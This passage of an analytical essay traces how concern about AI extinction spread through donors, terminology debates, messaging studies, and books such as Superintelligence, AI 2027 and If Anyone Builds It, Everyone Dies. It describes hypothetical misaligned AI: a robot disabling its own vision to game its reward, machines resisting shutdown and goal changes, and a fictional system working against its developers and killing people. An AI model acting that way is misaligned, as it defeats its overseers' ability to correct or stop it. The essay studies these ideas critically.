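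Some of Weiss-Blatt's evidence points to readers instead of donors. A Guardian journalist reported that an article on the worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. An investor's essay warning about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Several reporters told her that people give more attention to bad news. Donors can supply experts to quote, but newspapers would have had a commercial reason to print frightening stories anyway.

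Another problem with Sacks's version is that the donors care most about extinction, while Americans worry far more about misinformation, privacy and jobs. If the campaign had created the public's dislike of AI, extinction should not have come last among the dangers in the Seismic Foundation's research.

Nearly every lasting cause has donors, including the campaigns for AI, so having funding does little to explain why one succeeds. Effective altruists also backed cultured meat, and one person in that industry guessed that they made up 20% to 40% of its community, yet companies sold the meat only in limited quantities. The same community's results on AI have also varied widely. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter made headlines around the world but, as Frazier points out, did nothing to slow AI development.

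### Years of money without public attention

Between 2015 and 2022, the community had money, institutions and growing influence among technologists, but the public was still largely indifferent. Open Philanthropy was making large grants, the Future of Life Institute had received a fortune, and Bankman-Fried was promising another. At the end of that period, the Existential Risk Observatory still found very little public awareness of the risk. Awareness rose over the next four months, just after the community had lost one of its largest donors.

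A supporter of the community explanation can answer that the donors had not yet tried to reach the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar point as a criticism, arguing that a technical community issued its warnings before it had built a broad coalition. AI researchers are a fairer test because the donors did try to reach them, and the evidence from this group fits the explanation better. Researchers' support for giving safety research more priority had already grown before ChatGPT appeared. But AI systems also improved a great deal in those years, so the donors' efforts cannot explain all of that growth.

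The timing of the grants also suggests that attention and technology attracted money, as well as the reverse. Coefficient Giving's grantmaking grew about thirtyfold after ChatGPT, and the head of its AI safety grants attributes the urgency mainly to rapid AI progress and AI companies' rising revenue. But in its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the foundation takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field" seven years before ChatGPT, and the early grants did come first.

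The fear is older than these donors. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Turing and Good had similar thoughts, but they left no organisation to keep people discussing the subject, and interest faded. When ChatGPT made millions of people curious about AI, the later community had researchers ready to give interviews and an institute ready to organise an open letter within four months. Without them, ChatGPT would probably still have made people worry about their jobs and their children's homework, but far fewer would have heard that AI might lead to human extinction.

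## How that community named and framed the danger

By the time ChatGPT appeared, the people worried about superintelligence had been arguing for more than a decade about what to call the danger. They changed the name several times, usually because the old one put off somebody they wanted to persuade. At first they mostly wanted to persuade scientists, so they chose milder and more technical words. Once they also wanted to reach politicians and voters, many of them went back to saying that AI could kill everyone.

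### Dropping "singularity"

In 2001 Yudkowsky called his goal "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. After Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, most people who knew the word took it to mean accelerating technological change instead.

A LessWrong post, *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* (2012), gave an example of the trouble this caused. A potential supporter had sent the institute's summary of its mission to an AI researcher and asked whether the group was serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves, which the summary never mentioned. The post suggested four other names and asked readers for more. One of the four was "The Center for AI Safety", which a separate organisation later adopted.

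Several readers liked that name because it described the work. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of the word "singularity". Others objected to "Friendly" because outsiders might imagine androids befriending people. When somebody proposed the acronym CRISIS, another reader thought it sounded like Hollywood and preferred something "bland but respectable". But one reader pointed out that "singularity", unlike a duller name, attracted clever people comfortable with strange ideas about the far future, and that the institute had found many of its early supporters among them.

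That December, Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with the university. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its market research, scientists had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and recommended a general name like those of university departments. MIRI considered it an advantage that the new name didn't suggest danger.

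Joshua Fox, a supporter, welcomed the name change in *The Singularity Wars* (2013). He thought the university and the institute had almost nothing in common except the word "singularity", and that it was time to stop using it. He added that "artificial intelligence" had been taboo in the software industry since the field fell out of favour in the early 1990s. Staff at a software company where he had worked avoided the phrase even among themselves. MIRI had therefore managed to "ditch two taboo words at once". Fox thought the new name was perhaps too broad, because it would suit any AI research group, including one rushing to build the machine MIRI feared.

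### "AI safety" and the cleaning robot

The community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, an AI professor, describes this as an effort to make the fear of extinction respectable by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger belongs to the community and this is his own view of its motives, but his main example supports it fairly well.

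The example is a paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then at Google. He and his co-authors wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed AI systems, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
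2. **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
3. **Scalable oversight.** It cannot ask people about every object it finds, so it may throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers.
4. **Safe exploration.** It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. **Distributional shift.** It learns to clean offices, then uses the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

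Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

The robot's problems are nevertheless small versions of Bostrom's. A robot that breaks a vase and a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device both do what someone asked and ignore everything else. Amodei made this connection in a Future of Life Institute interview introduced by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*. He said that these problems, in an AI system more powerful than humans, could lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom described. He found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking but wanted to study problems he could test on existing systems, so he left extinction out partly for scientific reasons and not just for presentation.

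The milder framing seems to have helped the paper's reception. That summer, Conn had watched researchers at White House meetings on AI insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. Yet Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly opposed long-term worries, praised Amodei and his co-authors as "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei said journalists had also been kinder than he expected, writing about serious engineers instead of killer robots.

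Dan Hendrycks, another AI researcher, was more open about choosing words to suit an audience. He and his co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Hendrycks explained that they had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. He said they had also "kept x-risks implicit", hinted at them, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He wanted more than a third of the field to work on safety, and thought interesting problems and prestige would attract people better than philosophical arguments.

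Researchers' support for safety work grew before ChatGPT. The milder wording may have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from that of improving technology. The same is true of the donors' grants.

### "Alignment" and what it blurred

MIRI replaced the term "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in the autumn of 2014. Drafts of its research agenda still used the old term on 23 October but used the new one by 20 November, according to a participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The same person recalled that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, had suggested the word, but Russell told another participant that he had not coined the name. MIRI preferred "AI alignment" to Russell's "value alignment" because it thought the problem was wider than teaching a machine human values.

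The term "alignment" spread slowly. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* records that a newsletter and an online forum for researchers adopted it in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors in 2020. Then OpenAI's GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, gave engineers a practical use for it. GPT-3 continued whatever text people gave it. Given a list of English fruit names with their French translations, it could supply the French for "apple", but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction to translate. Engineers had to train such models to do what users asked, and they called this work alignment. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger recalls that problems most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to the field almost overnight.

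Krueger thinks this success also made the danger sound smaller. "Alignment" had meant making an AI system so trustworthy that people could safely hand power to it. It now often means getting a chatbot to do what its user wants, which leaves several harder questions open:

- Developers may be unable to tell whether a system that behaves well in tests really has the goals they intended.
- Training methods that work on today's systems may fail on a superintelligence that can trick the people testing it.
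- A system can faithfully serve a company or a dictator and still harm everyone else.

A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

"Safety" had a similar weakness. As *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* points out, people can already build AI that is safe in the sense that it won't destroy the world. The hard part is building one that is both safe and powerful enough to matter.

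Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, therefore used the narrower term "existential safety". They accepted that work on present-day problems, such as accidents with self-driving cars, might help prevent extinction, but warned that a method that works on today's systems and fails on stronger ones could give people a false sense of security. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction by AI at length, although several had come from people who worried about it. They said this was partly because researchers could explain the same work more concretely through smaller problems, and partly because science fiction had made the subject embarrassing for some academics.

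### The dispute with AI ethics over a word

A broad term like "AI safety" is also easier for people with other concerns to adopt. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that by early 2024 the United States had an AI Safety Institute whose remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for ensuring that banks' AI systems lend fairly. He suspected that researchers who worked on bias were broadening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts".

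Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti a different account. She said that university researchers and technology companies' safety teams had always understood safety broadly, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems.

If Krueger is right, people who feared extinction had broadened the term themselves years before, which counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion. But he also remembers AI ethics and AI safety as almost entirely separate fields, which doesn't fit well with Nelson's single, broad tradition of safety work. He blames some of the confusion on the community's earlier contrast between "short-term" and "long-term" safety, which grouped bias with car crashes and implied that extinction was a distant problem.

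The choice of word matters because it shapes institutions and budgets. A government that promises $100 million for "AI safety" could keep that promise by spending all the money on fair lending or all of it on preventing engineered plagues. Each side therefore has a reason to resist the other's definition, even if it thinks the other's work is worthwhile. Critch and Krueger saw more overlap, arguing that unfairness and lack of accountability are not usually threats to survival but could become so if AI grew powerful enough to affect the whole world.

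The same agenda had warned in 2020 that the subject could become partisan, and the broad label "AI safety" later made this easier. An attendee at a federal advisory committee's meeting in 2024 worried that the term now covered both political matters, such as content moderation, and non-political ones, such as preventing biological weapons. Albergotti reported a risk that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI". Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have since used this association to dismiss concern about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Some people responded by changing the name again, to "AI security".

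### Going back to plain words

Some of those who feared extinction tried a name too explicit to be broadened to other concerns. A March 2023 post on the blog of the former Singularity Institute called the alignment problem "AI notkilleveryoneism". The nickname sounded like a joke and never became the usual name for the field. Opponents were already calling the people who used it "doomers".

In 2024 MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its communications strategy stated the aim in three words, "Shut it Down", meaning that the major powers should stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI's communications manager wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to save her credibility for requests that politicians might grant. She gave three reasons for refusing:

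1. Many other organisations already took the diplomatic approach. Many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public, so nobody was filling the candid end of the debate.
2. Audiences are tired of political manipulation and can tell when someone is doing it.
3. A worldwide halt is such a large request that no milder message could persuade anyone to grant it.

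The third reason depends on what MIRI thinks would be enough to prevent extinction. Politicians usually compromise, and half of a spending plan may still be useful. But MIRI believes everyone would still die under a weakened law on superintelligence, so politicians have to understand why they need the full version. Someone who thinks modest rules would reduce the danger has less reason to accept this argument. MIRI also acknowledges that it might lose invitations and that its staff were probably making some mistakes.

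Other advocates kept more moderate aims but dropped the jargon. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead of "existential risk". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the research group Palisade, told video creators that "mesa-optimizers" and "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to most people. He had learned to tell strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and found they usually wanted to hear more.

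### The case against talking about extinction

The Seismic Foundation wants governments to prevent an AI catastrophe, but it argues that talking about extinction is a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe three psychological barriers:

- **Avoidance of death.** People who are reminded that they will die become defensive, hold on to the beliefs they already have and avoid the subject. A slogan such as "everyone dies" may catch their attention and then make them reject the message.
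- **Trouble with exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up. A story in which AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within a few years therefore feels unrealistic.
- **Lack of personal reference.** People remember and engage with information more easily when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to contradict this, because it frightened viewers and the authors themselves cite it as an example of successful campaigning. They answer that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

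The barriers come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experiments on AI. The second barrier is also narrower than the others, because it makes a rapid intelligence explosion hard to believe, but the fear of superintelligence does not depend on one.

Their stronger evidence comes from testing messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the 18 messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.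 Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well because nobody can call all of them important, but it cannot show that a message has no effect. A person who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages must still choose a least compelling one each time. If she always picks extinction when it appears, it scores as badly as if she had found it ridiculous. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One odd message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and badly written messages could have done the same to existential risk. The researchers also did not check whether anyone went on to sign a petition.

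In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk, and stayed very low afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news reports linked a chatbot to the suicide of a 16-year-old. The search data are presented only as an illustration, which is sensible because people can worry about something without searching for those terms.

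The foundation hopes that anger about familiar harms will lead to laws that also help prevent catastrophe. A politician who wants to protect teenagers from chatbots might require companies to test models before release, allow outside inspections and accept legal liability. Inspectors could later use the same powers to look for signs that a model is escaping control. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without addressing superintelligence.

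### The case for frankness

MIRI's supporters fear that if people campaign about jobs, politicians will pass laws that protect jobs but might not slow the development of superintelligence. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone, but talks only about chatbots and children, also misleads listeners about what worries her. They may trust her less if they find out.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, the institute's president, argues that a speaker's manner matters more than the listener's psychology. He says that if a speaker mentions extinction as though it were a shameful belief, listeners notice the embarrassment and treat it as one. They are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious threat. Soares draws on his own conversations, which are weaker evidence than a test on 1,063 people because he chose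 whom to talk to and had no comparison group.

Frankness has at least won over some influential people. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists praise from former national security officials. Publishers leave out rejections, so the list doesn't show how many officials disagreed. But it does show that a blunt message did not put off every serious reader, as the diplomats had feared it would. These officials are also a different audience from the foundation's, and a message that fails with most voters could still persuade the few people who advise presidents.

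Public opinion has since given each side some support. Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence in 2025 that concern about extinction was growing. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced a podcast by observing that people had collectively stopped discussing the end of the world. Yet unprompted awareness has grown, and most Americans told pollsters that September that they were concerned, which makes it harder to argue that people cannot take in the message. The foundation's point about priority has held up better, because in mid-2026 even voters who thought extinction likely seldom named AI among their top issues.

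### The charge that warnings invite violence

In 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and others in the industry blamed inflammatory language from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The charge is somewhat persuasive, because a person told that a few companies are about to kill his family may conclude that violence is self-defence, and a speaker who reaches millions cannot know how each of them will react. But Lehane has an interest in discrediting people who want to stop his company's work, and posts about a book do not establish that the book caused the attack.

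People who favour speaking frankly about the danger can reply that their argument does not support private violence. MIRI asks governments to agree on a halt and enforce it by law, and an attack on one executive would leave every other company free to continue. Yudkowsky's willingness to see states bomb data centres makes this harder to get across, although he was describing the enforcement of a treaty. If the warning is true, keeping quiet about it would endanger far more people than repeating it. That does not excuse careless language, but a speaker can say that AI may cause human extinction and, in the same speech, that attacking the people who build it is wrong and would not prevent extinction.

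## What the popular books did

Until 2014, the people who feared superintelligence wrote mostly for one another. That July, Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a dense philosophy book that unexpectedly became a bestseller. At least half a dozen books for general readers have since defended or attacked its argument.

These books could have increased attention by recruiting researchers, by giving influential people words and arguments to repeat, or by changing what the public believed. The evidence is strongest for their influence on a few powerful readers and weakest for their influence on the public.

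### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom planned a book about existential risks in general, but the AI chapter kept growing until he moved it into its own file, according to Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). The published book opens with a fable, which Bostrom leaves unfinished, about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the chick as a servant. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame an owl first, but most of the others want to get the egg and work out the details later.

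His argument depends on two claims that *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already set out for philosophers. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and a machine could use all that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

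Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom denies that a very clever machine would have to realise that counting sand is pointless. Even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, a machine could be a superb planner and still lack the ability to grasp them. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so to show that a bad outcome is likely, Bostrom also needs his claim that a simple goal would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

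The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so very different machines would pursue them. The sand-counting machine would have several:

- It would try to keep running, because it cannot count sand once somebody has switched it off.
- It would try to stop its programmers from giving it a new goal, because it would then count less sand.
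- It would try to become more intelligent and gather more resources, because both would help it count.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, a machine might change its own goals so that it really valued keeping promises, if that was the only way to get others to trust it. The thesis therefore describes only a tendency, but one that can be dangerous even when the machine's final goal sounds harmless.

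### The paperclip example

According to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, Bostrom first described his best-known example in 2003. In it, a machine's only goal is to own as many paperclips as possible. With roughly human intelligence, it might collect them, earn money to buy them or start making them. A superintelligent version would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including the things people need to live. Paperclips suit the example because few people have strong feelings about them, whereas a machine told to cure cancer or win a war would stir readers' hopes and fears about cancer or war.

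Asking for fewer paperclips doesn't solve the problem. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a critical review of Bostrom's book, retells his version in which someone asks for exactly one million. The machine makes them, then uses up the universe's resources checking its count. If it were 99.9% sure of the count and a huge new computer would make it 99.99% sure, a person would think the computer a waste of money. But the machine's only goal is to get the count right, so it has no better use for the money or anything else.

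The paperclip example was easy to retell, and journalists repeated it. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* introduced Bostrom as "the world's spookiest philosopher" and immediately turned to the example.

### Famous readers

*Superintelligence* reached number 17 on the New York Times list of bestselling science books for August 2014. That month Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended it and asked during a talk in China how anyone could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". Altman wrote in 2015 that the book was the best thing he had read about the risks of AI.

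Some readers also spent money. Musk pledged $10 million for academic research on AI safety and gave Bostrom's institute $1.5 million. Karnofsky turned to AI safety partly because he respected Bostrom's work. In December 2015, Musk, Altman, Thiel and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit, with $1 billion in promised funding.

The book does not fully explain this. Thiel had been giving money to Yudkowsky's institute for almost a decade before Bostrom published it. AI was also improving quickly, and Google had reportedly just paid half a billion dollars for DeepMind. But Musk and Altman both praised the book in public shortly before they helped to found OpenAI, so it probably had some influence on them. If so, the book's largest effect on the public may have come through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released seven years after its founding.

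British newspapers give some evidence that Bostrom's vocabulary spread. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", the term Bostrom had defined in 2002. In the British articles, Kurzweil's name disappeared after 2007, while Bostrom's kept appearing. Musk's name became more common from 2015, when he was calling AI humanity's "biggest existential threat".

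Across more than 2,000 English-language articles, however, the clear increase began only around 2017. Nerlich thinks advances in machine learning and growing ethical worries about algorithms probably caused it. The search did not adjust for the growth in news about AI, and it missed articles that described extinction in other words. Still, the three-year delay suggests the book gave journalists a term to use later, when they had other reasons to write about the danger.

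### What AI researchers thought of the book

Most of the prominent AI researchers were unimpressed. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", though he later praised the milder paper about cleaning robots. Another leading researcher compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought AI was "eons away".

Etzioni told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about time. In his view, nobody responsible expected anything remotely like real AI within five to ten years, but most computer scientists would accept that it was possible within a million years. Russell, Bostrom's best-known supporter in the field, answered with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.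 The story shows that an expert can be wrong about how far off a breakthrough is, but not that AI researchers were wrong, since other technologies, such as fusion power, have taken far longer than their supporters hoped.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the book's early chapters were the best survey of routes to superhuman intelligence he had seen. He rejected most of the rest, for four main reasons:

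- **Speed.** A machine that runs ten times as fast as another only saves time, because the slower one can do the same work if people wait.
- **Power.** Greater intelligence may bring little extra power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but they might be more like an elephant and a mouse.
- **Morality.** A machine that manipulates people must understand their morality, so programmers could simply tell it to follow that morality. Davis would have them choose a group of admirable dead people and forbid anything most of that group would seriously have disapproved of. He chose dead people because the machine could not change their minds.
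- **Control.** Engineers can put an off switch inside the machine where it cannot reach it, even a small grenade if necessary.

The argument about speed leaves out competition, where finishing ten years of research in one year could be decisive. The off switch works only if the program has not copied itself to another computer. Davis was half right about morality, because chatbots can now describe human moral standards fluently, but their developers still cannot guarantee that a chatbot will follow those standards.

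His doubt about power is harder to answer. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that he had exaggerated Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent. That is fair, but Bostrom's argument does require a superintelligence strong enough to overcome human resistance, and nobody knows how much intelligence that would take.

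Davis was more cautious than Bostrom in one way. He did not object to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, although he thought they would not be needed for a long time. Bostrom told researchers at the Royal Society in 2015 that it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence fully.

Hinton spoke at the same event. He told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He therefore accepted an important part of Bostrom's argument eight years before he warned the public. He seems to have lacked a reason to think the danger was close, which he could not have got from a book of philosophy.

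### Barrat, Tegmark, Russell and Ord

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, the year before *Superintelligence*. He wrote for general readers, and his title recalls Good's remark about the last invention people would need to make. In a preface to the 2023 edition, Barrat said he was glad that many researchers had begun to give similar warnings, but that he was frightened.

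Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reached a wider audience with *Life 3.0* (2017). He divides life into three stages. Bacteria cannot redesign their bodies or behaviour within a lifetime, humans can change their behaviour by learning, and a future machine could redesign its body as well. Tegmark gives as much attention to good futures as to bad ones, which may have helped the book appeal to people who disliked talk of doom. Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018.

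Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) was more useful to AI researchers because he proposed a solution. He wanted engineers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, instead of machines with fixed goals.

- If it goes ahead without asking, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points.
- If it lets the owner switch it off when the plan is harmful, it expects 0.6 × 10, or 6 points.

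The robot does better by leaving the switch alone only if its owner can judge the plan better than it can. The owner of a superintelligence may not be able to do that.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covered every kind of existential risk and was most influential within effective altruism, the movement he helped to start. Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI in the next hundred years, and a one in a thousand chance of one from climate change. These estimates were his own judgements, not measurements, but they gave donors and students a simple reason to choose AI over other causes. He published the book at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when readers had a more immediate disaster to think about.

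### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* online in April 2025. The story, told month by month, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI agents that speed up its own research. China steals one of the models, and the two countries race to develop more advanced AI. By late 2027, OpenBrain has evidence that its newest system is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on and the machines kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

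The authors extended trends in computing power and AI ability, ran war games in which people played governments and companies, and asked experts for comments. A detailed story is easier to remember than a probability, but readers may think the added detail makes the story more probable, which is the conjunction fallacy that YouGov described.

Vice President JD Vance, the most powerful person known to have read "AI 2027", mentioned it in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. But he worried that if America paused its work on AI, China would not. The scenario describes such a race, so a politician could finish it more determined to win than to slow down.

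The year in the title was the one the authors considered most likely when they began writing, though they thought AI could easily take longer. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's own estimate for artificial general intelligence was "around 2030." Critics treated the change as a failed prediction. The new estimate put the danger a few years later, which matters much less to someone deciding whether to prepare than it does to a book's publicity.

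### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book that September. They updated Bostrom's argument for AI systems that nobody programs by hand:

1. Engineers create a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well. They cannot read its goals in those numbers, or correct a bad goal as they would correct a line of code.
2. Systems that pursue goals do better at many tasks, so training favours them.
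3. The goals that result are extremely unlikely to be the ones the engineers wanted.
4. A superintelligence would beat humanity as reliably as the best chess programs beat people, and would take the resources people need, so everyone would die.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat MIRI's call for a worldwide halt, perhaps with an exception for narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The third step in their argument is the most disputed. They think that giving a machine even slightly wrong goals would be fatal, but someone can agree that engineers will never get the goals exactly right and still expect them to get close enough for people to survive.

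The book entered the New York Times bestseller list for hardcover nonfiction, but the list gives a rank and no sales figures. Reviewers disagreed about it:

- Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, found its claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome.
- David Shariatmadari of The Guardian thought everyone who cares about the future should read it.
- Steven Levy of Wired found the scenarios too bizarre to believe, but could not be sure the authors were wrong.
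- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in The Times Literary Supplement that the situation was worrying, but much less so than they suggested.
- Clara Collier complained in Asterisk, an effective altruist magazine, that they had not fully explained their premises.

Collier's review is evidence against the idea that the community simply promoted its own book. The range of publications also shows how much press coverage had changed since 2014, most of which then treated the subject as a curiosity.

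El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that *AI 2027* and the book both rely on Good's intelligence explosion, which nobody had observed in sixty years, and that they distract from unemployment, surveillance and the power of a few companies. As evidence that progress was slowing, he cited a rise in spending on AI research from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on a standard test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But results on that test cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as scores neared that limit. His point that people still directed the research was stronger, though it has weakened since because AI now does a growing part of that work.

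*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews people who expect catastrophe, people who expect great benefits, and heads of AI companies. Any worry the film caused did not make AI a leading political issue, since few voters in Jain's poll about two months later ranked it among their top issues.

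### The books on the other side

Other authors argued in 2025 that extinction is the wrong thing to fear. Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* that technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence, space colonies and eternal life rest on bad science. He thinks the fear of extinction shares their main error, the belief that technology can keep growing without limit. Becker also reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Atlantic and called them earnest but "just wrong".

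In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for several kinds of automation. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both exaggerate what the machines can do, and this exaggeration helps the companies that sell them. *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, covers OpenAI's history and the people harmed by its growth, such as Kenyan workers who read violent and abusive text for low wages so that chatbots would not repeat it.

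Hao's evidence about workers holds whether or not superintelligence is possible. Bender and Hanna's argument depends more on what AI can do, so it has become harder to defend as the systems have improved. None of them wanted to spread the fear of extinction, but they had to describe it to argue against it. A reader of *The AI Con* might become less concerned about extinction by AI but more likely to mention it to a pollster.

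### *The Terminator* and other films

A sceptic can reasonably ask what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* added, since films had shown machines turning on people long before any of these books. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999. *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom's book in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the theme back to the golems of the Talmud, artificial beings made by people.

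Fiction influenced the theory too. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, argued that science fiction helped motivate the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he dislikes science fiction, though his institute had a poster of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, and he compared the institute's logo to the black monolith in the same film. I. J. Good thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously, and Vinge wrote it. Hawking and Russell's 2014 newspaper article about the danger started from a new film, *Transcendence*.

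The books differ from the films, in which the danger ends at the last minute. In *2001* an astronaut disconnects HAL, and in *WarGames* (1983) a computer stops just before it starts a nuclear war. Bostrom found such rescues hard to believe. The machine he described is also not a villain, because it does not hate people.

Films better explain why people worry about AI extinction risk when asked than why they think of it unprompted. In December 2022, 38 years after *The Terminator* came out, few Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction. Most people had apparently regarded the idea as fiction. The press sometimes encouraged this, as when British tabloids nicknamed a new Cambridge research centre on existential risk the centre for "Terminator studies". Yet when YouGov asked Americans about the risk directly four months later, nearly half were concerned. Nearly everyone could picture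 what the question meant, most likely because of films.

### Researchers, leaders and the public

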